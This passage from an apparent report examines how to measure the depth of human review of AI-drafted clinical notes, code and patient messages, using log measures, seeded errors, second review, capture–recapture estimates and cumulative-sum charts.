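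For half of the students, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two faults during training. These students later checked more readings when no alarm was on, and 18% of them overlooked the first fault the aid missed after training, compared with 80% of the others. They were no better at verifying diagnoses, so experience with one kind of failure did not make them more careful in general.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguished readings that were necessary to verify a diagnosis from those that were only useful. In their first experiment, 42 students had an aid and 14 worked without one. As the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, students opened fewer of the readings that were only useful but still opened about 94% of the necessary ones. A log of everything they opened would have shown less checking, though most of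 the readings they stopped opening were not needed to verify the diagnosis.

When the aid then gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were not too difficult to interpret. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The two groups had not differed in pace before the error, so the extra time probably came from noticing the contradiction, and time per reading would not have identified the careful students beforehand.

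A second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether people had taken in the readings they opened. The researchers stopped the simulation right after each student's decision about a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis, and five of them had opened all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not report them correctly, a failure Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low.

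In the terms used for drafts, the verification score measures coverage of the evidence, and these students had full coverage but poor scrutiny. A hospital could calculate a rough equivalent by listing the lines of a note that have a source elsewhere in the record, such as doses and blood results, and counting how many of those sources the clinician opened. The score would be harder to interpret than in Berlin, because a doctor who wrote the prescription ten minutes ago may remember the dose, whereas the students could learn the state of the spacecraft only by clicking.

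### Comments and approvals in code review

Programmers often leave written traces of review. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment on a particular line, request changes or approve the pull request. A comment about a specific fault in a line is good evidence that the reviewer read that line, but not that they read the rest of the file. A request for changes shows that the reviewer objected to something, though not necessarily to the code. An approval with no comment is as ambiguous as an edit distance of zero, because even careful reviewers have nothing to add to good code.

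*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses inline comments per review as a measure of effort. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses human inline comments per thousand lines changed in reviewed pull requests, counting at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request. The cap presumably stops a few talkative reviewers from dominating the figure. Three comments on a 500-line change give a rate of six per thousand. If an AI agent adds 1,500 lines of routine test code to the same change, the rate falls to 1.5, even if the reviewer reads the original 500 lines just as carefully.

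Comments from automated accounts can inflate these counts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that bots accounted for about 38% of review records and half of all comments at one software company. The researchers identified the bots by their usernames and repetitive behaviour and checked unclear cases by hand. Large projects can also distort an average, so *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates rates for each repository before combining them.

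Reviewers also comment for reasons other than reporting faults. One respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* had stopped writing long educational comments on pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output. A reviewer may see little point in teaching someone who didn't write the code. That reviewer would then leave fewer comments even if they read just as closely.

### Human comments on AI-generated pull requests

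*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had comments only from AI agents, and the remaining 16% had some visible human participation.

Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 61% includes some that people may have examined and approved silently. The figure also depends heavily on the repositories. In those where the researchers could compare AI-generated and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-generated ones had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind, with unreviewed pull requests counted in the total. In the remaining repositories, 74% of the AI-generated pull requests had no recorded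 review.

The content of human comments did differ between AI-generated and human-written pull requests. The researchers used text patterns to sort the comments into instructions to an AI agent, commands to other automated tools, and everything else, which they called human review. In a hand check of 800 comments, the sorting was 96.5% accurate. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on AI-generated pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Among pull requests where people took part, the counts work out to about 1.4 human-review comments per AI-generated pull request and 2.4 per human-written one. The study did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

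A count of human comments would therefore overstate how much direct feedback people gave on AI-generated code. But the categories do not reliably show whether someone inspected the code. Someone who tells an agent to fix a particular fault may have found it by reading the code closely, while "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", counts as human review even if the person read nothing. Sorting comments by whether they identify something specific in the code would be more useful for estimating review depth, though Duma and colleagues found it hard to reliably separate substantive feedback from routine remarks.

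### Checks that leave no trace

Revision logs don't record checking that happens outside the document. Two programmers may go through a change together at one desk before one of them approves it without comment. A doctor may check a detail by asking a nurse which arm had the rash. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described what they did when an answer seemed off, which included searching the web, comparing other sites and asking someone. An organisation could log some of the searches by monitoring more software, but not the conversations.

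For clinical notes, the largest gap in the logs is checking done from memory. Fox and colleagues list whether an examination took place among the points that only the signing clinician can still check. If a draft describes a normal abdominal examination that never happened, the record and the recording may contain nothing that contradicts it, but the doctor can reject the sentence in a second because she remembers the visit. If the examination did happen, she can confirm the sentence just as quickly, and her log will be the same as that of a doctor who didn't check the sentence.

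*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors at AI companies hold meetings of perhaps 90 minutes to question the people responsible for a piece of work about what they understood when they approved it. The auditors would choose some of the work to examine with the help of logs and the rest at random. If a quarter of all contributions would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No hospital could question doctors for 90 minutes about each note, but it could ask them a few questions about a random sample of recently signed notes. The questions would have to come soon after signing, before the doctor forgets the visit, and without warning, so that she can't reread the note first.

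## Testing the measures against known errors

Ordinary logs can't give the detection rate, *d*, because they leave out the errors that reviewers missed. To calculate it, someone has to know which drafts contained an error, independently of the review. An organisation can plant known errors, called seeded errors, and count how many its reviewers catch. Or it can have a second person review the same drafts and compare the two lists of errors.

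### Faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a seeded test with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each physician reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

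PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so *d* was about 33%. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with its error still in it.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. Those edits would look like review in a log. Asking the physicians would not have revealed the problem either, because 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

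The 33% applies to these four errors under these conditions. The patients were fictitious, so no physician could draw on her memory of them, and nobody would be harmed if she missed an error. Both facts could make *d* lower than in a real clinic. But physicians who know that researchers will read their replies may take more care than usual.

### How precise a seeded test is

Suppose a clinic plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 15. The estimate of *d* is 75%, but with another 20 errors they might have caught 12 or 18. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, is

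(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96. For 15 out of 20 it runs from about 53% to 89%. The clinic therefore can't tell whether its reviewers miss nearly half of such errors or only one in nine.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Estimate of *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
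| 20 | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 71% to 79% |

Planting a hundred errors may be manageable across a whole hospital but not for one clinician. If she signs 20 notes a day and the hospital plants an error in 2% of them, she will receive only 20 errors in 50 working days, and her habits may change in that time.

The interval also accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that every planted error is equally likely to be caught and that each catch is independent of the others. If all 20 errors are wrong doses, or one reviewer handles most of them, the true uncertainty about the clinic's *d* is larger than the formula gives.

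### Which errors to plant

An organisation could get almost any value of *d* by choosing easy or hard errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of AI systems on 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, that researchers planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Three of the strongest caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most errors of any kind. The study did not test people, but they would probably also do better on blatant errors.

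The planted errors should therefore resemble those that reviewers face. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, and the discarded ones averaged 0.69. Obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name, were rarer in the used drafts, but failures to refer a patient for more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common. That difference is only one or two of the 132 messages, so the evidence is weak. Still, if clinicians discard drafts with obvious faults before they start editing, a test seeded mostly with wrong names would overestimate *d* for the remaining drafts.

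Omissions are hard to plant because a note can state the same fact in several places. When Fox and colleagues built their test notes for AI judges, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place in a note. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 of the results passed verification. In most of the others, the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If a clinic deletes an allergy from the allergy list but leaves it in the treatment plan, the allergy isn't truly omitted, and a reviewer who misses the deletion is easier to excuse.

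Even well-made planted errors may not predict performance on real ones. With one prompt, an AI judge flagged 37% of notes with a planted omission and 6% of intact notes. Fox and colleagues found that, on notes from commercial scribes, the same prompt flagged 85% of those with a verified omission and 44% of those in which a panel had found nothing wrong. Part of the reason is that each planted omission removed exactly one fact, while the real notes were generally less complete. A person who learned to review on test notes could have the same difficulty.

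### The Clover experiment

Biro and colleagues measured *d* but did not test whether log measures could have predicted it. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, recorded both in the same sessions. They built Clover, a code completion tool that suggests one line at a time, and gave it to students in a first-year Java course at Temple University, who had an hour to solve a standard exercise called the rainfall problem. Occasionally, the researchers had Clover make a wrong suggestion, which they call an attention check. For example, a student who needed "count++" might see "count--", which lowers the count. Students were not told about the checks beforehand. The researchers analysed data from 55 students, after excluding one whose average dwell time was extreme.

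| Metric | Definition | Average per student |
|---|---|---|
| Tab accept | Pressing the tab key to insert a suggestion, without changing or deleting it straight away | 17.1 times |
| Slow accept | Typing the suggestion out character by character | 1.3 times |
| Accept then modify | Inserting with the tab key, then immediately editing | 17.7 times |
| Accept then delete | Inserting with the tab key, then immediately deleting | 0.6 times |
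| Ignore | Typing something else, running the code or clicking elsewhere | 36.3 times |
| Dwell time | Time from the suggestion's appearance to the student's first action | 12.2 seconds |
| Task performance | Number of the exercise's 26 tests that the program passed | 10.4 tests |

Tab accepts and slow accepts count as acceptance, and the next three actions count as rejection. A student fails a check by accepting the wrong line with either kind of accept. The tab acceptance rate is tab accepts divided by all suggestions shown, and the failed-check rate is failed checks divided by all checks shown.

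Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key failed far more checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Much of this correlation is built into the definitions, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the acceptance rate is a good warning sign. A student who accepts every suggestion has to fail every check, and one who accepts none has to pass them all. The checks are also counted among the suggestions in the tab acceptance rate, so each wrong line accepted with the tab key raises both that rate and the failure rate.

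| Student | Sound suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Carla | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

A class of students like Ana and Ben would produce a very strong correlation, although none of them can tell a sound suggestion from a wrong one. Carla can, but her failed-check rate is the same as Ben's. The difference between the acceptance rates for sound and wrong suggestions measures judgement better than either rate alone, so a seeded test should also record what reviewers do with sound drafts.

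Dwell time had a correlation of −0.26 with failed checks, so students who waited longer before acting tended to fail slightly fewer. Dwell time accounts for about 7% of the variation in the students' rankings. With 55 students, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in 20.

Even this weak link may come from acceptance habits. Students who accepted suggestions with the tab key more often also acted faster (the correlation between tab acceptance rate and dwell time was −0.47). With the tab acceptance rate held constant, the three correlations imply a correlation of about +0.14 between dwell time and failed checks, so longer dwell time is no further sign of care.

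Dwell time also had a correlation of −0.17 with task performance. The negative sign means that longer dwell times went with slightly worse performance, although Hutchison and colleagues say in their discussion that performance was slightly better. The correlation is too small to establish either. Failing checks was also only weakly correlated with the final result (−0.17). A student can accept a wrong line, run the program, see a test fail and repair it. Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks.

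Clover's users ignored about half of the suggestions, and ignoring a wrong suggestion counts as passing the check. A student who pays no attention to Clover therefore gets a perfect score, whereas a doctor who pays no attention to a wrong line in a note signs it. This difference from professional review affects all these figures. Clover's students were also beginners who handled one line at a time, could test their code immediately and received credit regardless of how well they did. An employer shouldn't use these correlations to set a limit on acceptance or dwell time for professionals, but could copy the design, which records log measures and known errors for the same people.

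### Independent second review

A second review needs no planted errors. Suppose reviewers A and B separately check the same drafts. A finds 12 errors, B finds 15, and nine are on both lists. B's 15 errors serve as a test for A, who found nine of them, or 60%. If A finds 60% of all errors, and that comes to 12, there must be 20 in total. The general formula is

estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both

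which here is 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20. By the same reasoning, B's detection rate is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The two found 18 different errors between them, so the estimate implies two that neither found. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture, because they use it to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals that turn up in a second catch.

The figures are as imprecise as those from a small seeded test. A's 60% is based on 15 errors, and its Wilson interval runs from 36% to 80%. The figures are also rates per error, so the organisation would have to count faulty drafts instead to get *d* as defined for drafts.

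The method assumes independence, meaning that A is just as likely to find an error that B found as one that B missed. That is seldom quite true, because some errors are harder than others for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 30% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 60 errors, and 45 of those are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 80 and a detection rate of 75%, when the true figures are 100 and 60%.

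Ghanem writes the general relationship as a covariance, for the case of one AI model writing code and another checking it. Applied to two reviewers, it is

chance that both miss an error = A's miss rate × B's miss rate + covariance

In the example, each reviewer misses 40% of errors, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 16% of them. But both miss 25%, and the difference of nine percentage points is the covariance. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two doctors with similar training may also overlook the same things.

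Overlap does not reveal errors that neither reviewer can find. If the drafts in the first example also contained ten undetectable omissions, the counts would still be 12, 15 and nine, and the estimate would still be 20, although A had found only 12 of 30. Something similar happened when Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, and Litvak knew about them only because he had planted them.

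Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If A concentrates on medication and B on the patient's history, they will find few of the same errors even if both are careful. With three shared errors instead of nine, the estimated total would be 60 and A's detection rate 20%. To keep the reviews independent and comparable, both people need the original draft and the same instructions, and B must not see A's edits.

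The formula doesn't suit the figures in *To Err Is Human* (2025). An AI checker looked for mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported. The AI rated 76 of these as substantive and the researchers rated 86 that way, with 62 on both lists. The formula would give the AI a detection rate of 62 out of 86, or 72%. But both lists include only mistakes the AI had already found, so the overlap measures agreement about which mistakes matter. In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, the AI found 60%.

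False entries on a list also distort the estimates. If B wrongly marks five extra passages as errors and A doesn't, the estimated total rises from 20 to 27 and A's apparent detection rate falls to 45%. Someone has to confirm the entries first, and the result depends on how strict that person is, as it did in the scribe census by Fox and colleagues.

An organisation can also combine the two methods. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on an AI's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted errors. If a second review suggests that doctors miss 40% of the scribe's own errors, and they miss 25% of planted ones, the ratio is 1.6. The planted errors were then too easy to spot, so the 75% catch rate from the seeded test is too high for the scribe's own errors.

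### Test images and calibrated questions

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In a system called threat image projection, X-ray machines occasionally insert a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag, record whether the security officer spots it, and then give the officer feedback. Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One year later* that the idea is older than airport screening. The psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

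Planted images appear throughout the day, so they can show when detection falls. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on. A clinic that tested its doctors only in the first few minutes of the day could overestimate their usual *d*.

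Even with this much data, judging individuals is difficult. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough, and using many images that represent the items officers are supposed to find. It also recommends accounting for the difficulty of each image, which depends on the angle of the weapon and the clutter in the bag. For clinical notes, difficulty would depend on the length of the note and how plausible the wrong statement sounds. Two doctors who each catch 15 of 20 planted errors may differ a good deal in skill if one had harder notes.

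Planted images can also look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists several kinds of flaw, such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or a bomb that floats at 45 degrees above a neatly packed laptop. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that such images may undermine the system. A planted sentence in a note could stand out in the same way if it used "milligrams" where the scribe always writes "mg". Reviewers would then notice the change of style without checking the dose.

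The language-learning company Duolingo uses a similar method for written material. Its English test uses questions that AI generates and people review, first for quality and then for fairness. Von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* that the company periodically mixes calibrated items into the review pool to check each reviewer's accuracy and consistency. Two people review every question for fairness, and the company measures how well they agree. High agreement shows that they apply similar standards, but both could still overlook the same biased question, which the calibrated items can expose.

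Duolingo may also flag reviewers for more training if they pass every item. Like the upper limit on *d* from the acceptance rate, this check works only if enough of the items were faulty. That is much easier to establish with calibrated items, because the company can give each reviewer some faulty ones.

### Rare errors and expected tests

People detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, because they become readier to say nothing is there. Threat image projection exists partly to counter this, with planted images that keep officers in the habit of finding something even though real bombs almost never appear. Biro and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their simulation, where most drafts had no error and the physicians may have become less vigilant as they went on. If so, doctors whose AI drafts are wrong less often than four times in 18 might catch even less than a third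 of the errors.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a model of why a sensible reviewer would check less when errors are rare. Suppose that an error, if there is one, takes an average of five minutes of checking to find and ten minutes to fix, and that a missed error costs 600 minutes of work later. The chance of finding an error rises with checking time, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. The checking time that minimises the total expected cost is

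checking time = 5 minutes × ln(expected error rate ÷ 0.85%)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 0.85% is five minutes divided by the 590 minutes that a catch saves, and below that error rate checking isn't worth the time.

| Error rate the reviewer expects | Actual error rate | Checking time per draft | *d* | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
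| 1% | 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 10% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5% |

In the first two rows, *d* drops from 92% to 15% but the same share of drafts goes out with an error. A low *d* may therefore reflect a reasonable use of time when errors are rare. In the third row, the reviewer has the same low *d* because she trusts the AI too much, and ten times as many errors get through.

The model implies that planting errors for a seeded test can change what the test is measuring. If the test raises the error rate in a clinic's drafts from 1% to 10%, reviewers who notice will check more, and the test could give a *d* of 92% when the ordinary figure is 15%. Real people don't calculate like this, and Lijo tested the predictions only on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures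 in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

People can still miss errors when they are frequent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists went from 80% to 20%.

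Reviewers may also take more care if they expect a test. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of the others. The difference is in the expected direction, although reporting an error afterwards is not the same as catching it at the time. Researchers therefore often keep the details of the errors from participants. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Hutchison and colleagues gave people wrong AI advice on six of 24 chest X-rays without telling them how often or where it would be wrong.

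An employer can hardly keep a testing programme secret for long, and may not want to deceive its staff. Permanent testing partly solves the problem. Airport officers know that any bag may contain a planted image, so they take the same care under test as they normally do. The resulting *d* is valid while the testing continues, but may fall if the airport stops. The planted errors still have to stay secret. Ghanem advises treating them as sensitive and rotating them, since anyone who learns what they look like can search only for those.

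### The danger of planting errors in live records

A planted image of a bomb disappears from the screen once the officer has responded, but an overdose planted in a patient's note would stay there if the doctor missed it. If a hospital planted one error in each of 20 notes and its doctors missed two thirds of them, as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, about 13 signed notes would contain a false statement that the hospital had put there. The software could hold each test note back after the doctor signed it and restore the correct text, but a nurse might need the note in the meantime, or the correction might fail.

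*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing message tools in an isolated environment, because connecting an unfinished tool to live health records threatens the integrity of the data. A hospital could test its reviewers the same way, with invented patients in a copy of the record system. This is simple to do for code, because a company can plant a fault in a set of changes that its software will always block from the main program.

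When the patient is invented, the doctor has no memory of a visit to check the note against. A hospital could have her see an actor playing the patient and then review a note with planted errors, but each test would take clinic time, and 20 tests per doctor would be expensive.

A second review of notes that doctors have already signed adds no false information to anyone's record, and may find errors in time to correct them. The second reviewer wasn't at the visit, so she needs the recording or transcript to find what the doctor missed. If the scribe deletes both within days, the hospital has to choose which notes to review before then.

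## How a shift from full review to spot-checking would appear in the data

A seeded test measures the detection rate, *d*, at one point in time. Between tests, an organisation has only its logs to tell whether a reviewer who used to read every draft has begun to read only some. This shift would change her logs, but averages can hide or exaggerate the change, and better drafts or new software can change the logs in a similar way.

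### A mixture of full checks and skims

Suppose a reviewer fully checks a share *s* of her drafts, picked more or less at random, and skims the rest. A full check takes 120 seconds and catches 80% of errors. A skim takes 10 seconds and catches 10%. Then

mean time = 120 × *s* + 10 × (1 − *s*) seconds

*d* = 80% × *s* + 10% × (1 − *s*)

| Share fully checked (*s*) | Mean time | Median time | *d* |
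|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 80% |
| 80% | 98 seconds | 120 seconds | 66% |
| 60% | 76 seconds | 120 seconds | 52% |
| 40% | 54 seconds | 10 seconds | 38% |
| 30% | 43 seconds | 10 seconds | 31% |

The mean and *d* fall steadily, but the median stays at 120 seconds as long as more than half of the reviews are full checks. A manager who watched only the median would see no change while *d* fell from 80% to 52%. When *s* then fell from 51% to 49%, the median would drop by 110 seconds, although *d* would fall by only 1.4 percentage points.

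Real reviews vary in length, which makes the drop more gradual but doesn't remove it. If about two thirds of full checks take between 85 and 170 seconds, and skim times vary by the same proportion, the median falls from 86 seconds when *s* is 60% to 14 seconds when *s* is 40%.

A mean review time of 43 seconds fits this reviewer at an *s* of 30%, but it also fits someone who spends 43 seconds on every draft. A chart of how many reviews took each length of time would distinguish the two. This reviewer's times would cluster around 10 and 120 seconds, with almost nothing between them, while the other's would form a single cluster around 43 seconds. Longer drafts take longer to read, so an analyst should divide each time by the length of the draft before charting them.

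Researchers who study tests have a similar problem with people who answer too quickly to have thought about the question. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) describes a framework that treats response times as a mixture of two distributions, one for engaged and one for disengaged answers. The chance that someone engages depends on both the person and the question. For drafts, a program could estimate *s* by fitting two such distributions to the recorded times. Estimating *d* would still require known errors, and interruptions could make some skims look like full checks.

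The order of the reviews adds information. If *s* is 30% and the reviewer picks drafts at random, any given 20 reviews in a row have less than a one in a thousand chance of all being skims. Frequent runs of that length would suggest that she stops checking for whole stretches, perhaps at the end of a clinic. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) similarly models people as switching between an engaged and a lapsed state, with probabilities that depend on circumstances.

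### Thinner checks and targeted checks

Random spot-checking is only one way to cut the average review from 120 to 43 seconds. In uniform thinning, the reviewer gives every draft slightly less attention. In targeted spot-checking, she fully checks the drafts most likely to contain a serious error and skims the others.

To compare them, suppose that checking has diminishing returns, as in Lijo's model, and follows the curve *d* = 1 − exp(−time/75 seconds). *d* is then 80% at 120 seconds, as in the example, and 44% at 43 seconds. For targeted spot-checking, suppose that 80% of the faulty drafts are among the 30% that she checks fully.

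| Pattern | Mean time | Median time | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot-checking | 43 seconds | 10 seconds | 31% |
| Uniform thinning | 43 seconds | 43 seconds | 44% |
| Targeted spot-checking | 43 seconds | 10 seconds | 66% |

Uniform thinning catches more errors than random spot-checking here because reviewers find errors fastest in the first seconds of a check. Random spot-checking could do better if the important errors took a minimum time to find, for example because the reviewer had to open the prescription and compare the dose. Targeted spot-checking catches more than twice as many errors as random spot-checking, although the two have exactly the same distribution of times. They differ in which drafts get the long reviews, so an analyst needs information about the drafts as well as the times.

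| Record | Random spot-checking | Uniform thinning | Targeted spot-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More very short reviews, among risky and routine drafts alike | Most reviews a little shorter | More very short reviews, almost all of routine drafts |
| Acceptance | Rises for all kinds of draft | Rises for all kinds of draft | Rises for routine drafts only |
| Edits | More drafts with no edits, the others edited as heavily as before | Smaller edits, mostly to faults that stand out | Unchanged on risky drafts, fewer on routine ones |
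| Comments | More silent approvals, the other reviews as detailed as before | Fewer or shorter comments on most drafts | Unchanged on risky drafts, fewer on routine ones |

Acceptance may rise mostly because the reviewer makes fewer minor style edits. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error and she restyles 10% of drafts. If she moves from full review to random spot-checking at an *s* of 30% and restyles as often as before, the acceptance rate rises from 86.4% to 88.6%. If she restyles only 2% of the drafts she skims, it rises to 94.2%. Nearly three quarters of that larger rise comes from less restyling, and the rest comes from errors she no longer catches.

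*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several signs that could distinguish targeted checking from the other patterns, including review time that doesn't increase as an agent's work becomes more complex and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. It also suggests tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time, though less disagreement could just mean the agent makes fewer mistakes.

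### Rival explanations

If a hospital's acceptance rate rises and its review time falls over a year, at least five things besides shallower checking could explain the change. Each needs a separate comparison to test it.

| Explanation | Comparison that tests it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The drafts got better | Reviewers' decisions on a fixed set of old drafts | Reviewers may take more care with a test set |
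| Reviewers got faster with practice | Periodic seeded errors, to see whether *d* holds | Few errors per reviewer, so wide intervals |
| The cases got easier | Drafts of the same type and length, or human-written work on the same mix of cases | Type and length capture difficulty only roughly |
| Different people now do the reviewing | The same reviewers over time | Those who stay may differ from those who leave |
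| New software changed the work or the logging | Human-written work in the same software, before and after the update | The update may affect only AI drafts |

A change in who reviews the drafts can raise the acceptance rate even if nobody changes how they work. If one doctor accepts 95% of drafts and another accepts 80%, their combined rate is 87.5% when they split the drafts equally. If the first doctor's share rises to 80% of the drafts, the combined rate becomes 92%. Plotting each doctor's rate separately would show two flat lines.

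Comparing AI drafts with human-written work can show how much of a trend would have happened anyway. Suppose acceptance of AI drafts rises from 80% to 90%, while acceptance of notes by junior doctors rises from 80% to 84% in the same clinics and software. If the two rates would have risen equally without any change specific to AI drafts, four of the ten points come from causes that affect both, such as easier cases, a new approval button or reviewers in a hurry. The other six could reflect better AI drafts or more trust in them.

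*Habituation at the Gate* applies several of these controls to pull requests by AI agents. It compares earlier and later reviews by the same 400 people, which controls for staff changes, and checks that the median size of the changes did not fall. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since 20 lines in a payment system may need more thought than 500 lines of routine tests. The study also tries to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, which is hard within one person's history because both only increase.

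The study uses human-written pull requests from the same repositories as a control, and 728 people reviewed both these and agents' pull requests. Only 26 people had reviewed enough of the agents' work in both periods to track changes in each person's reviews, so the study compares the two kinds of pull request month by month for the whole group. A group trend could still reflect who was reviewing in a given month.

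The study favours habituation over justified trust partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had fewer faults. The agents all received updates during the period, and the study acknowledges that it had no direct measure of their code's quality.

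To help tell shallower review from better drafts or more practice, a hospital could give a reviewer the same set of drafts, with known errors, a year apart. If she accepts more of them the second time, better drafts can't be the reason. If she is faster and catches as many errors, practice is a good explanation. If she is faster and catches fewer, her checking has become shallower, at least on that set. She may remember the drafts, so the hospital would need several sets of similar difficulty.

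### Detecting a change with a cumulative-sum chart

Weekly figures vary by chance. Gaube and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor overrides and the time people take to process AI output, and that senior staff separate random variation from systematic drift. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is a standard way to do this. It adds up small deviations in one direction, so a modest change that persists eventually stands out.

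Suppose a clinic reviews 100 drafts a week and counts the reviews that are too short to be full checks. In a stable period, the share averages 20% with a standard deviation of four percentage points. For each week, the analyst calculates *z*, the number of standard deviations above 20%. The version for detecting increases, as JMP, a maker of statistical software, defines it, is

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *z* − *k*)

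The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and the chart signals a change when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*. The following example uses an invented series, with *k* set to 0.5 and *h* to 5.

| Week | Short reviews | *z* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 26% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 19% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 24% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
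| 7 | 27% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 26% | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 28% | 2.0 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.5 | 5.25 |

The high figure in week 3 is chance, and the sum soon returns to zero. From week 6 the share stays high, and the sum passes 5 in week 10, although no single week is more than two standard deviations above the baseline. The sum was last at zero in week 5, so the clinic should look for something that changed around week 6, such as a software release or a new rota. If short reviews are skims, then in the earlier model *s* has fallen from 80% to about 74%, and *d* from 66% to about 62%.

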